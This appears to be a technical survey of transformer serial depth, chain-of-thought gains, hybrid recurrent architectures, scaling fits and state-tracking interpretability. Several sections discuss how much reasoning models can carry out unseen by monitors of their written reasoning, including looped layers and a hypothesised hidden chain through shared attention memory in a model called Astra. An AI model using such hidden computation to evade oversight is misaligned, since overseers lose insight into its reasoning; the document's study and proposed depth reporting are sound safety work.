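These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest one. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a step more broadly, as any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. Several operations can then fit into one step, which gives the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model a depth of 1,954. That total comes from 22 layers of 73 steps each, 4 layers that attend to the whole input and have 79 steps each, and 32 steps for choosing the output token. It is less than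 half of the other count for the same network, so only depths counted the same way are comparable.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers, with logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *n* + 17)

With 60 layers, vectors of *d* = 4,096 numbers and *n* = 256,000 tokens, each layer takes 48 + 18 + 17 = 83 steps, so the whole pass takes 4,980. Most of these steps add up long lists of products, so the number of inferences a model can make in a row is closer to the number of layers than to the number of steps.

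Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many active parameters. By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000 steps.

Step counts can mislead when models differ in design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, are shallower than ordinary ones. Their program counted 4,096 steps for one such model, but that model had only 28 layers. Engels, McDougall and colleagues later ran the same program on Gemma 4 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). They got 21,235 steps for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary one with 31 billion. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Redwood Research traced 12,200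 steps to a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. The routine has no trained weights, so it can't contain any reasoning.

### The same models with and without written steps

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models in 16-bit precision, once with instructions to answer directly and once with instructions to reason step by step. Direct answers could have at most 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on programming, while step-by-step answers could have up to 2,048. The table shows the percentage each model got right, first answering directly and then reasoning step by step.

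| Test | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Qwen-2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
| MATH, competition problems | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

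Written steps added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and almost nothing on MMLU and ARC. They didn't make answers to MMLU questions worse, contrary to Kurtulush's prediction. They made the smallest model worse at programming, and Kurtulush doesn't explain why. The gains in mathematics weren't due to memorized answers, because written steps still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the school problems.

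The results by length of problem are consistent with the idea that a model's depth limits what it can work out without written steps. Answering directly, the largest model got about 54% of the school problems right when they took one to three calculations, 18% when they took four to six, and 7% when they took seven or more (only 14 problems). With written steps it stayed above 91% throughout. But depth can't explain why it got only 54% of the shortest problems right when answering directly, since one to three calculations should fit into 64 layers. The breakdown for programming can't settle the question, because its figures for the largest model add up to about 16% right without steps, while the overall score is 62%.

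Kurtulush's setup also doesn't isolate depth. A reply of 32 tokens takes 32 passes through the model, and a reply of 2,048 tokens gives the model far more computation of every kind. The high scores on MMLU and ARC may come partly from questions that were in the training data. Kurtulush acknowledges all of this, and also that Chen, Peng and Wu's lower bound, which inspired the study, applies only to unimaginably long inputs.

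The study's use of complexity theory is less careful. Kurtulush classes the mathematics tests as P-complete, meaning as hard as anything in P, but a complexity class describes how the computation a task needs grows with the size of the input, and the school problems take only two to eight steps. Kurtulush also wrongly repeats that transformers can't compute parity at any scale, though weights that compute it exist, and connects this to the ARC results. That link is weak, since an AI judge agreed with the parity label for only 1.5% of the ARC questions.

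### How far newer models get in one pass

Meaningless "filler" tokens, like the blank tokens in the theorems, give a network more places to compute in parallel but can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. They can therefore help separate the effect of extra parallel computation from that of extra depth. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right without filler and 51% when filler such as a list of numbers came before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Filler did not help models released before 2024.

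*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) compares transformers, from small ones trained from scratch to large pretrained models, on planning problems that require looking several moves ahead without writing anything down. The models found deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but they fell well short of the 15 or more steps that small transformers had managed in a different experiment, where the training data mixed easy and hard problems. Training therefore limited these models before they had used all the depth their architecture allows.

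### What a reader can infer

If a model solves a task that needs more serial depth than one pass provides, it must have passed some intermediate results through the text. It is hard to show that a particular task needs that much depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning a series of actions when chance affects the outcomes, which no shallow circuit can do if widely held conjectures are true. Other tasks, such as tracking five cups, only look serial, so a model that gets them right without written steps could have done all its reasoning in an ordinary pass.

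According to the theory, a model doesn't need to write any steps for problems below the limit. It can answer most exam questions directly, and any reasoning it writes for them may have no effect on the answer.

In practice, models need written steps well before they reach the theoretical limit. The thirteen models mentioned earlier followed at most 3.6 linked lines of a program in one pass, although some had dozens of layers. This gap makes written reasoning more informative today than the theory guarantees. But the gap depends on training, which can narrow it without any change to the architecture. For example, a small fine-tuned addition let models follow more lines.

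Even the steps a model must write down may make no sense to a reader. Suppose a model tracks five cups by writing one token after each swap. There are 120 possible arrangements, so 120 arbitrary symbols would work just as well as spelling out the order of the cups. The text would contain all the intermediate results, but a reader who didn't know the code couldn't understand them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect written reasoning to stay mostly readable, because models first learn what words mean by predicting human text. They add that this argument weakens if later training mainly rewards right answers. Redwood Research counts a model's text as readable even if it becomes garbled during training, because it wanted a measure that companies can calculate before training, when nobody can know how legible the reasoning will be.

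### Designs that leave more of the work unwritten

The maximum length of the hidden chain depends on the design. The table uses the network from the rule of thumb, with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 256,000 tokens.

| Design | Length of the hidden chain | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | One pass | About 5,000 steps |
| Looped transformer that runs all its layers four times per token | One pass times the number of repeats | About 20,000 |
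| Linear recurrent network, such as Mamba or DeltaNet | One pass plus the rounds needed to combine updates | Moderately more than a transformer |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Grows with the number of tokens | About 3 million |
| Transformer that reasons in 1,000 vectors | One pass times the number of vectors | About 5 million |
| Model with a permanent memory that people can't read | Grows each time the model reads and rewrites the memory | No limit |

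A model that reasons in vectors feeds the final vector from each pass back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so it can run thousands of passes before it produces anything readable.

For recurrent networks, the table's figures depend on whether the memory updates are linear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' general formula for recurrent designs gives a depth that grows with the number of tokens, because the memory passes from each token to the next. But a circuit can combine linear updates in pairs instead of one after another, and opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit. Redwood Research therefore counts Mamba and DeltaNet as only moderately deeper than transformers, even though in use they update their memory one token at a time.

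The count also depends on what people consider readable. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, revises a block of text up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along the draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens according to their probabilities. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 steps if these vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model, and 23,571 steps if they are readable. To test whether the vectors are readable, they rebuilt each one from only its eight most likely tokens, and the model's benchmark scores didn't drop. Many of the eight tokens were arbitrary, but the more likely ones were mostly guesses at the final text. Redwood Research still treats the vectors as unreadable, and expects translations like this to work less well in larger models.

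Looped layers became a public issue in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had used them in part of GPT-6 Astra. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow and loop much more. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, replied that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as adding layers does. Looping doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning, though the model may need fewer written steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that capping the number of loops also caps the hidden depth.

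Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had limited the looping and that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research expects ordinary transformers to double in depth every three to four years if training compute keeps growing as it has, so a doubling since GPT-4 came out in 2023 would be about normal.

Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, measured what Astra can do without written reasoning. The model gets a list of small calculations such as `b = b - d`, each depending on earlier results, and must give only the final value. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Because Astra could sometimes guess the result from statistical patterns, Baert made two stricter versions, one using only swaps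 and the other using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still handled lists about three times as long as the others could.

A model whose depth is at most twice GPT-4's can do this if GPT-4 used little of the depth it had. A longer list of swaps needs hardly any more depth when the network combines the swaps in pairs. Baert suggests a different possibility, which involves looped models that save memory by keeping the attention data from only the latest few repeats. Suppose a model repeats a block ten times per token and has five storage slots. The sixth repeat overwrites the data from the first, so the first repeat for the next token reads what the sixth repeat worked out for this one. Results can then pass from late repeats back to early ones without appearing in the text, and each token adds about five repeats to this hidden chain.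 After 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 repeats long, even if the tokens are filler.

OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's design to settle whether it works like this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a large part of it. Redwood has proposed that companies report the opaque serial depth of their strongest models and let outside evaluators check the figures. If Baert is right about shared storage, the reports would have to give the depth over a whole reply as well as for a single token.

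## Whether a more expressive architecture scales better

Looped layers, recurrent layers and similar additions let a network compute more in one pass. The proofs of this cover a few tasks on inputs of unlimited length, but a scaling curve shows the average loss on ordinary text. So an addition could give a network new abilities without improving its loss, or improve the loss for an unrelated reason.

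In his 2025 doctoral dissertation, William Merrill proposed the expressivity thesis, a design rule that an architecture should be able to represent as many natural tasks as possible, provided that people can still train it and scale it up. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to a 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid*. The rule goes against an older view in machine learning that a very flexible model will fit chance patterns in its training data and do badly on new data. Merrill, Li and colleagues reply that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, so designers can use an architecture that allows many solutions and let training select among them.

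The need to train in parallel limits how expressive an architecture can be. If one pass could do every task in P, hardware couldn't process a long text in parallel during training, unless P equals NC, which few specialists believe. Designers therefore look for ways to add expressive power while giving up little parallelism. Linear recurrent layers do this but are poor at recall, so hybrid models combine them with attention layers.

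### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can do a task that neither kind of layer can do alone. They call it state-based recall, and it looks like this in code:

```
bits = [1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 3, 6, 1, 4, 0
a, c = c, a
a, e = e, a
bits[a] = ?
```

The first swap sets `a` to 1 and the second sets it to 0. The answer is the bit at position 0, which is 1.

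If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer with logarithmic precision can't do this for arbitrarily many swaps. Suppose the list has a single 1, at the position that `c` starts with. The answer is 1 exactly when that position ends up in `a`, so a network that solved the task could also track five cups. A recurrent network can't do it either, whether or not TC0 is smaller than NC1. The swaps come after the list and determine which bit matters, so the network has to store the whole list, and a long enough list won't fit in a fixed-size memory.

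A hybrid can solve the task in two ways. Recurrent layers can track the five variables, and then an attention layer can fetch the bit at the position stored in `a`. Or attention can fetch all five bits first, and recurrent layers can then swap them, because the swaps don't depend on what the variables contain. Nobody knows whether alternating between the two kinds of layer more than once adds power.

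Blank tokens let a hybrid compute more. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of fixed depth with polynomially many blanks can do every task in NC1, while a transformer with blanks stays in TC0. Their proof uses Barrington's theorem, which turns any NC1 task into a series of reorderings of five items. The attention layers write the reorderings onto the blanks, and the recurrent layers apply them in order.

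### What small models learned

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer networks on three tasks: tracking variables, looking up a bit, and state-based recall. The recurrent layers were Gated DeltaNet (GDN), in one version with β up to 2, which can swap two memory entries exactly, and another with β up to 1. The hybrids had three GDN layers followed by one attention layer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the largest size (128 updates, 128 bits, or both).

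| Task | Guessing | Transformer | GDN, β up to 2 | GDN, β up to 1 | Hybrid, β up to 2 | Hybrid, β up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track five variables | 20 | 23 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Look up a bit | 50 | 96 | 68 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| State-based recall | 50 | 54 | 64 | 57 | 100 | 57 |

The pattern matches what the theory predicts, but the theorems can't explain all of it. The transformer got only 51% right with four updates, even though its four layers could easily combine that many in pairs, so much of that failure must come from training.

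The same goes for the recurrent network's trouble with recall. Its memory was large enough, with more than 16,000 numbers in each layer and only 128 bits to store. Interference is a likelier obstacle. A GDN head stores each item under a key, a vector with at most 64 numbers here, and no more than 64 such keys can be at right angles to each other. Beyond that, items start to mix. The network recalled 32 bits perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to 83% with 64.

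These are also the best runs from a search over training settings, so they show what each design can learn, and a typical run may do worse.

### The comparison at 7 billion parameters

Olmo 3 is an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In three of every four layers, its attention covers only the latest 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with GDN layers with β up to 2 and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter. Merrill and colleagues removed two attention heads per layer to match the two models in size and training speed, which left Olmo Hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 6.8 billion.

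Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its final MMLU score with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks the saving ranged from 19% to 58%. The scores at later stages are more mixed:

| Stage and test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Pretraining: code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Further training on selected data: mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
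| Further training on selected data: code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Further training on selected data: MMLU Pro, harder exam questions | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Training on long texts: RULER, a test of long-text skills, at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| Training on human preferences: MMLU | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Training on human preferences: AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23.5 | 10.1 |

A different way of handling positions raised Olmo Hybrid's RULER score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, though, Olmo 3 was slightly ahead.

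This is one of the cleanest large comparisons available, but besides its architecture, Olmo Hybrid also had a newer data mix and a smoother learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues trained an early version on the old mix and saw similar trends at the start of training.

### What the scaling fits show

They removed these differences in a series of smaller runs, training a transformer, a pure GDN network and a hybrid with identical data and settings at seven sizes from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured the loss at 10 to 160 training tokens per parameter, then fitted the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to the 35 losses of each design.

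When Merrill and colleagues fitted all five constants, the exponents α and β hardly differed between designs, given the uncertainty. They therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and fitted only *E*, *A* and *B*. *B* determines how much loss a shortage of data adds. Its fitted value was 94.9 for the transformer (95% confidence interval 88.7 to 102.0) and 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1), and the intervals don't overlap.

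To turn this into tokens, we can ask when the data terms are equal:

94.9 / *D*ₜ^0.22 = 83.7 / *D*ₕ^0.22, so *D*ₜ / *D*ₕ = (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.134^4.55 ≈ 1.8

The transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid. But this assumes that the other two terms are the same for both designs, and they aren't. In the same fit, *E* is 1.597 for the hybrid and 1.569 for the transformer, while *A* is 70.1 and 71.8. *E* doesn't shrink with scale, but the data term does. Here is the hybrid's loss minus the transformer's according to the full formula:

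| Part of the loss | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | +0.028 | +0.028 |
| Limited size | −0.018 | −0.012 |
| Limited data | −0.061 | −0.017 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.001 |

By this fit, the hybrid's advantage almost disappears at the size of the real models. But Olmo Hybrid finished with a lower loss than Olmo 3, 2.14 compared with 2.17. The intervals for *E* overlap, so the hybrid's higher value may be noise.

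The fit with free exponents predicted Olmo Hybrid's loss to within 0.3%, and it projects a token saving that grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The intervals are very wide, from 0.9 to 3.5 times at 7 billion parameters and from 0.7 to 5.8 times at 70 billion, so both include no saving at all. The same method missed the loss of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 1.7%, which is more than the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The smaller runs are good evidence that the hybrid uses data better at up to a billion parameters, but they don't show whether it still does at 70 billion.

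### Why new abilities might lower the average loss

Tracking swaps has little to do with answering the exam questions in MMLU, so it isn't obvious why a network that can track swaps should need less training to answer those questions. Merrill and colleagues look for an explanation in a theory of where scaling laws come from.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes three assumptions. The first is that predicting text takes many separate skills, each of which a model has either learned or not. The second is that models learn the most useful skills first. The third is that skill frequency follows a power law, so the *k*th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1).

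Suppose α is 1, so the most common skill is needed for 61% of tokens, the second for a quarter of that, and the third for a ninth. Suppose also that a model learns a skill after seeing 100 tokens that need it. With 1 million training tokens, it learns the 78 most common skills, because about 100 of those tokens need the 78th. With 100 million, it learns 780, and the share of tokens that need an unlearned skill falls from 0.78% to 0.078%. A hundred times the data therefore cuts the avoidable loss to a tenth, which is a power law with exponent 1/2. For other values of α, the exponent is α/(α+1) for data and α for parameters.

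Loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 parity tasks, each on its own three bits, with task frequencies that follow a power law. Small networks learned each task abruptly at some scale, while the total loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes. For some tokens it dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several, from which they infer that most tokens need several skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. In some regimes of its model, the loss depends on how closely a network can approximate the data distribution as a whole, so a smooth power law doesn't prove that networks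 learn separate skills.

The exponents don't quite match either. The refitted Hoffmann formula has an exponent of 0.348 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

### Adding tasks that an architecture can't express

Merrill and colleagues add three assumptions of their own:

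1. Each skill is either expressible or inexpressible for a given architecture. This is random, with the same probability ε of being inexpressible for rare and common skills.
2. Learning an inexpressible skill may reduce the loss by less, because the network only approximates it.
3. An inexpressible skill may take more parameters and more examples, because the network has to store a large table of cases where a small general method would have been enough.

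Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 million training tokens, a transformer cannot express 5% of skills and needs 10,000 examples to learn each of them, while a hybrid can express every skill. The transformer learns the skills it can express up to rank 780 but the others only up to rank 78, so its unlearned skills affect 0.95 × 0.078% + 0.05 × 0.78% = 0.113% of tokens. The hybrid reaches the same figure with only 48 million tokens, even though 95% of the skills are equally hard for both designs.

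The general formula makes it possible to work backwards from the measured values of *B*. If the hybrid can express everything, if inexpressible skills need *r* times as many examples, and if learning them helps as much as learning any other skill, the ratio of the two *B*s is 1 − ε + ε*r*^0.22. The measured ratio is 1.134, which leaves these possibilities:

| Examples an inexpressible skill needs, compared with an expressible one | Share of skills that must be inexpressible for the transformer |
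|---|---|
| 10 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 4% |

Nobody has measured either column for real text, so the theory is compatible with the gap but doesn't predict its size. The theorem that more expressive power always improves scaling also depends on the second and third assumptions, which make inexpressible skills less rewarding or more resource-intensive from the start.

Merrill and colleagues judge that their curves are best fit by a version of the theory in which inexpressible skills need more examples but no extra parameters, and a model that has learned them does as well on them as on other skills. This version has trouble explaining the 49% saving on MMLU. It assumes that a model learns each expressible skill after the same number of examples, whatever else it can or can't express, so the saving would have to come from questions that depend on skills a transformer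 can't express. In another version, inexpressible skills also use up more parameters, so a hybrid has more room for everything else. That would explain gains on unrelated tasks, but the fits don't clearly show that the hybrid needs fewer parameters. Merrill and colleagues call the theory a plausible explanation and warn against reading much into its numbers.

Another, smaller mismatch is that the theory requires a lower exponent for data than for parameters, but the fit that gives the values of *B* sets the two equal.

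### Evidence that something else helps

The strongest evidence against the link comes from Merrill and colleagues' experiments. Restricting β to at most 1 badly hurt the small hybrid's performance on swaps and on state-based recall, as the first table shows, but it made almost no difference in the scaling runs. On their benchmark suite at the 1-billion size, the hybrid scored 0.669 bits per byte of correct answer with β up to 2 and 0.667 with β up to 1 (lower is better), compared with 0.682 for the transformer. Among pure GDN networks, the restricted version was slightly better at most sizes.

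Tests of the finished model support the same conclusion. Olmo Hybrid scored at chance on swaps in StateBench, so it had gained its advantage over Olmo 3 without learning the kind of task that motivated its design.

A defender of the thesis can answer that GDN adds expressive power even with β up to 1, since with fixed precision it can still do every overwriting task and a transformer can't. Overwriting is common in ordinary text, since people move and prices change, but long series of swaps are rare. On this account, the experiment removed an ability that hardly matters for text and kept one that does. This would also fit the results for Mamba hybrids, which scaled worse than GDN hybrids and can't track five cups if TC0 is smaller than NC1. But at each nominal size the GDN hybrids had 7% to 31% more parameters than the Mamba hybrids, which may explain part of the difference.

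A result from Alibaba's Qwen models is harder to answer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three models trained on 480 billion tokens, each with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. One has full attention in every layer. The other two have it in every fourth layer, and in the remaining layers one uses GDN and the other uses attention to the latest 128 tokens.

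| Layers other than full attention | Average over nine benchmarks | MATH | EvalPlus (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Attention to the latest 128 tokens | 51.2 | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| GDN | 53.8 | 54.0 | 49.7 |

Attention limited to the last 128 tokens can't add expressive power, because full attention can learn to ignore everything further back. The average still rose by 1.3 points, so some of the benefit of a hybrid may come from making good weights easier to find in training. GDN added another 2.7 points, some of which may come from greater expressive power, for example in remembering things from further back.

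Training stability may also help, because a steadier run makes better use of its data, regardless of what the model's layers can express. Merrill and colleagues counted how often the gradient, which determines each change to the weights, was at least six standard deviations away from its recent average. These spikes became more frequent as Olmo 3's training went on, while their rate stayed low and flat for Olmo Hybrid.

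### What other developers chose

Several developers have released large hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) and *Olmo Hybrid* describe the designs of most of them, and *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes the Ring models.

| Model | Layers other than full attention | Share of full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, up to 397 billion parameters | GDN | 25% |
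| Kimi Linear, 48 billion (3 billion active) | A variant of GDN | 25% |
| Ring-mini-linear | Linear attention | 20% |
| Ring-flash-linear | Linear attention | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion (3 billion active) | Mamba-2 | 15% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | Mamba-2 | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | None | 100% |

Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear keep β at or below 1, so they can't do exact swaps. The Ring developers also fitted scaling curves, and hybrids had a lower loss than pure attention at every training budget they plotted. This is the third set of scaling results to favour hybrids, and these hybrids used linear attention, which according to Merrill and colleagues can't track the five cups either.

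Scores of finished models are weaker evidence about architecture, because developers train on different data. Kimi Linear scored 68.5 on a set of mathematics tests after training on 6 trillion tokens, while the transformer Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 67.2 after 36 trillion and Nemotron-H scored 54.6 after 15 trillion. The contrast between Falcon Mamba and Olmo Hybrid is large enough to be informative. They are close in parameters and training tokens, but Falcon Mamba has no attention. Its RULER score fell from 68 on inputs of 4,000 tokens to 5 at 32,000 and 0 at 64,000, while Olmo Hybrid's fell from 93 to 85.

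The Chinese company MiniMax instead went from a hybrid architecture back to full attention. Its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a kind of linear attention. Linear attention works like a recurrent layer. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), one head with vectors of *d* numbers amounts to a recurrent network with a memory of *d*² + *d* numbers. The later model M2 uses full attention in every layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the hybrids had seemed to match full attention on standard tests such as MMLU and MATH, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting several facts in a chain. Hybrids with attention to nearby tokens also got worse at retrieval and multi-hop reasoning, even after trillions of tokens of further training. Software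 for linear attention was also less mature. Explaining the decision, MiniMax (2025) wrote that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it definitively beats full attention in production.

The retreat may be temporary. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company planned a new form of sparse attention for M3, in which each token draws on only some of the others. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in hybrids with several different proportions of attention. Some alternated the two kinds of layer and others ran them in parallel, but none became reliable at two-hop reasoning.

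Expressive power doesn't explain these failures, because a hybrid with enough attention layers can still do what those layers could do alone. A theory that compares only what architectures can represent would have predicted that M2 would lose nothing by using a hybrid. *RATTENTION* (2025) also found no improvement from adding Mamba-2 or GDN to a model that already combined three kinds of attention, probably because the mixture was harder to train.

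### What a builder can decide now

Both the proofs and the experiments indicate that a general language model needs some attention layers, but the exact mix matters less than using a hybrid at all. In the Olmo runs at the 1-billion-parameter size, hybrids with 50%, 25% and 12.5% attention scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675 bits per byte, all better than the transformer's 0.682. Spacing the attention layers evenly was slightly better than putting them in the middle, so a reasonable default is to use attention in a quarter of the layers, evenly spaced.

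Hybrids use less memory, which is a reason to choose one even if its loss is no better. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration stores 512 megabytes when the model runs, while a GDN layer stores about 1 megabyte at any length. The precision of the GDN layer's memory matters because the network rewrites it at every token, and rounding errors can add up. Olmo Hybrid scored much lower until its developers switched off an automatic code optimization. Storing the memory in 32 bits instead of 16 gave similar scores to switching the optimization off, even with it on.

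The theory gives little reason to add layers to a model that already has several dozen, and trained models don't use all their depth. Extra training on the task takes fewer resources, so it makes sense to try that first.

Builders of products that must track a long series of changes whose order matters can plan to have the model write out its steps or use a tool, without waiting for a better architecture. At Claude Opus 5.5's rate in the room-swapping test, 10,000 swaps would take roughly 250,000 tokens, and an ordinary program is the better choice at that length.

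Trial runs are still needed to choose the recurrent layer and to find out whether the hybrid will keep its advantage at full size. They take fairly little compute. By the usual estimate of 6*ND* operations, one design's full set of runs in the Olmo scaling study takes between 1% and 2% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model. But small runs can mislead. A Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters and lost to it at 1 billion, and MiniMax saw its hybrids' weakness only at a larger scale. The trials therefore have to cover several sizes and test retrieval and multi-hop questions as well as average loss. Later training needs separate trials. Merrill and colleagues reused Olmo 3's recipe for that stage, and they expect that adapting its data to the hybrid could improve the mathematics scores.

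## Whether the theory helps turn a trained network into a readable program

An engineer can choose an architecture by running trials, without knowing how the trained network gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm the network runs, in a form that people can read and check. This is hard because many algorithms give the same answers on any set of test questions, and nothing in a table of a few million weights marks where one step of the algorithm ends and the next begins.

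Knowing what an architecture can compute should narrow the search for the program a trained network runs. In one pass, a network with 12 layers can't run an algorithm that takes 100 steps, each depending on the one before. Many proofs also describe an algorithm that would work, such as combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, so researchers know which intermediate results to look for and in which layers.

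### Four ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tried this on the cups problem. They fine-tuned language models to give the order of three or five objects after every step in a series of 100 rearrangements. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer that had already learned to predict ordinary text. They considered four algorithms:

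- The sequential algorithm adds one rearrangement per layer, so 100 rearrangements take about 100 layers.
- The parallel algorithm takes a fixed number of layers at any length. It exists for three objects, but not for five if TC0 is smaller than NC1.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and needs seven layers for 100 rearrangements.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out, in a fixed number of layers, whether the final order is an odd or an even number of swaps away from the starting order. This rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the right one among the rest by combining pairs.

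The parallel algorithm works for three objects because every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation by zero, one or two places, with or without one fixed swap after it. A rotation that comes after an odd number of swaps counts as negative. So the network can compute the parity of the swaps before each rotation, add up the signed rotations, and take the remainder after dividing by 3. For example, if we rotate by one place, swap, and rotate by one place again, the rotations cancel and only the swap is left.

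Li and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first is a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the current order of the objects from the network's vector at one position after one layer. A successful probe shows that the vector contains this information, but not that the network uses it.

The second measurement, patching, tests whether the network uses the information in its vectors. The researchers run the network on a series of rearrangements, then on the same series with a different first rearrangement. They then repeat the changed run, but replace the vectors at the first few positions after some layer with those from the original run. If this restores the original answer, those vectors carried the information about the first rearrangement that the network needed. To score this, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the network's probability for the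 original answer to its probability for the changed one. If this is 4 in the original run, −4 in the changed run and 2 after patching, the score is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so patching recovered three quarters of the difference.

Each algorithm predicts its own results. For a series of eight rearrangements, they are:

| Algorithm | Positions (of 8) where a probe finds the right order after layers 1, 2 and 3 | How many of the first positions one must patch after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Probe for parity alone |
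|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Improves slowly or not at all |
| Parallel | All 8 from some fixed layer on | Only the first until that layer, then all 8 | Perfect from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | Improves along with the order, or not at all |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 if the change keeps the parity; all 8 from an early layer on if it doesn't | Perfect from an early layer on |

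The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Both groups appeared with three objects and with five, and models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes fell into different groups. Probing and patching always placed a model in the same group. Only models in the parity-associative group had early-layer attention heads that attended to odd-parity rearrangements. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm.

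Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer series, while parity-associative models got the order wrong at lengths where they still got the parity right. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict parity.

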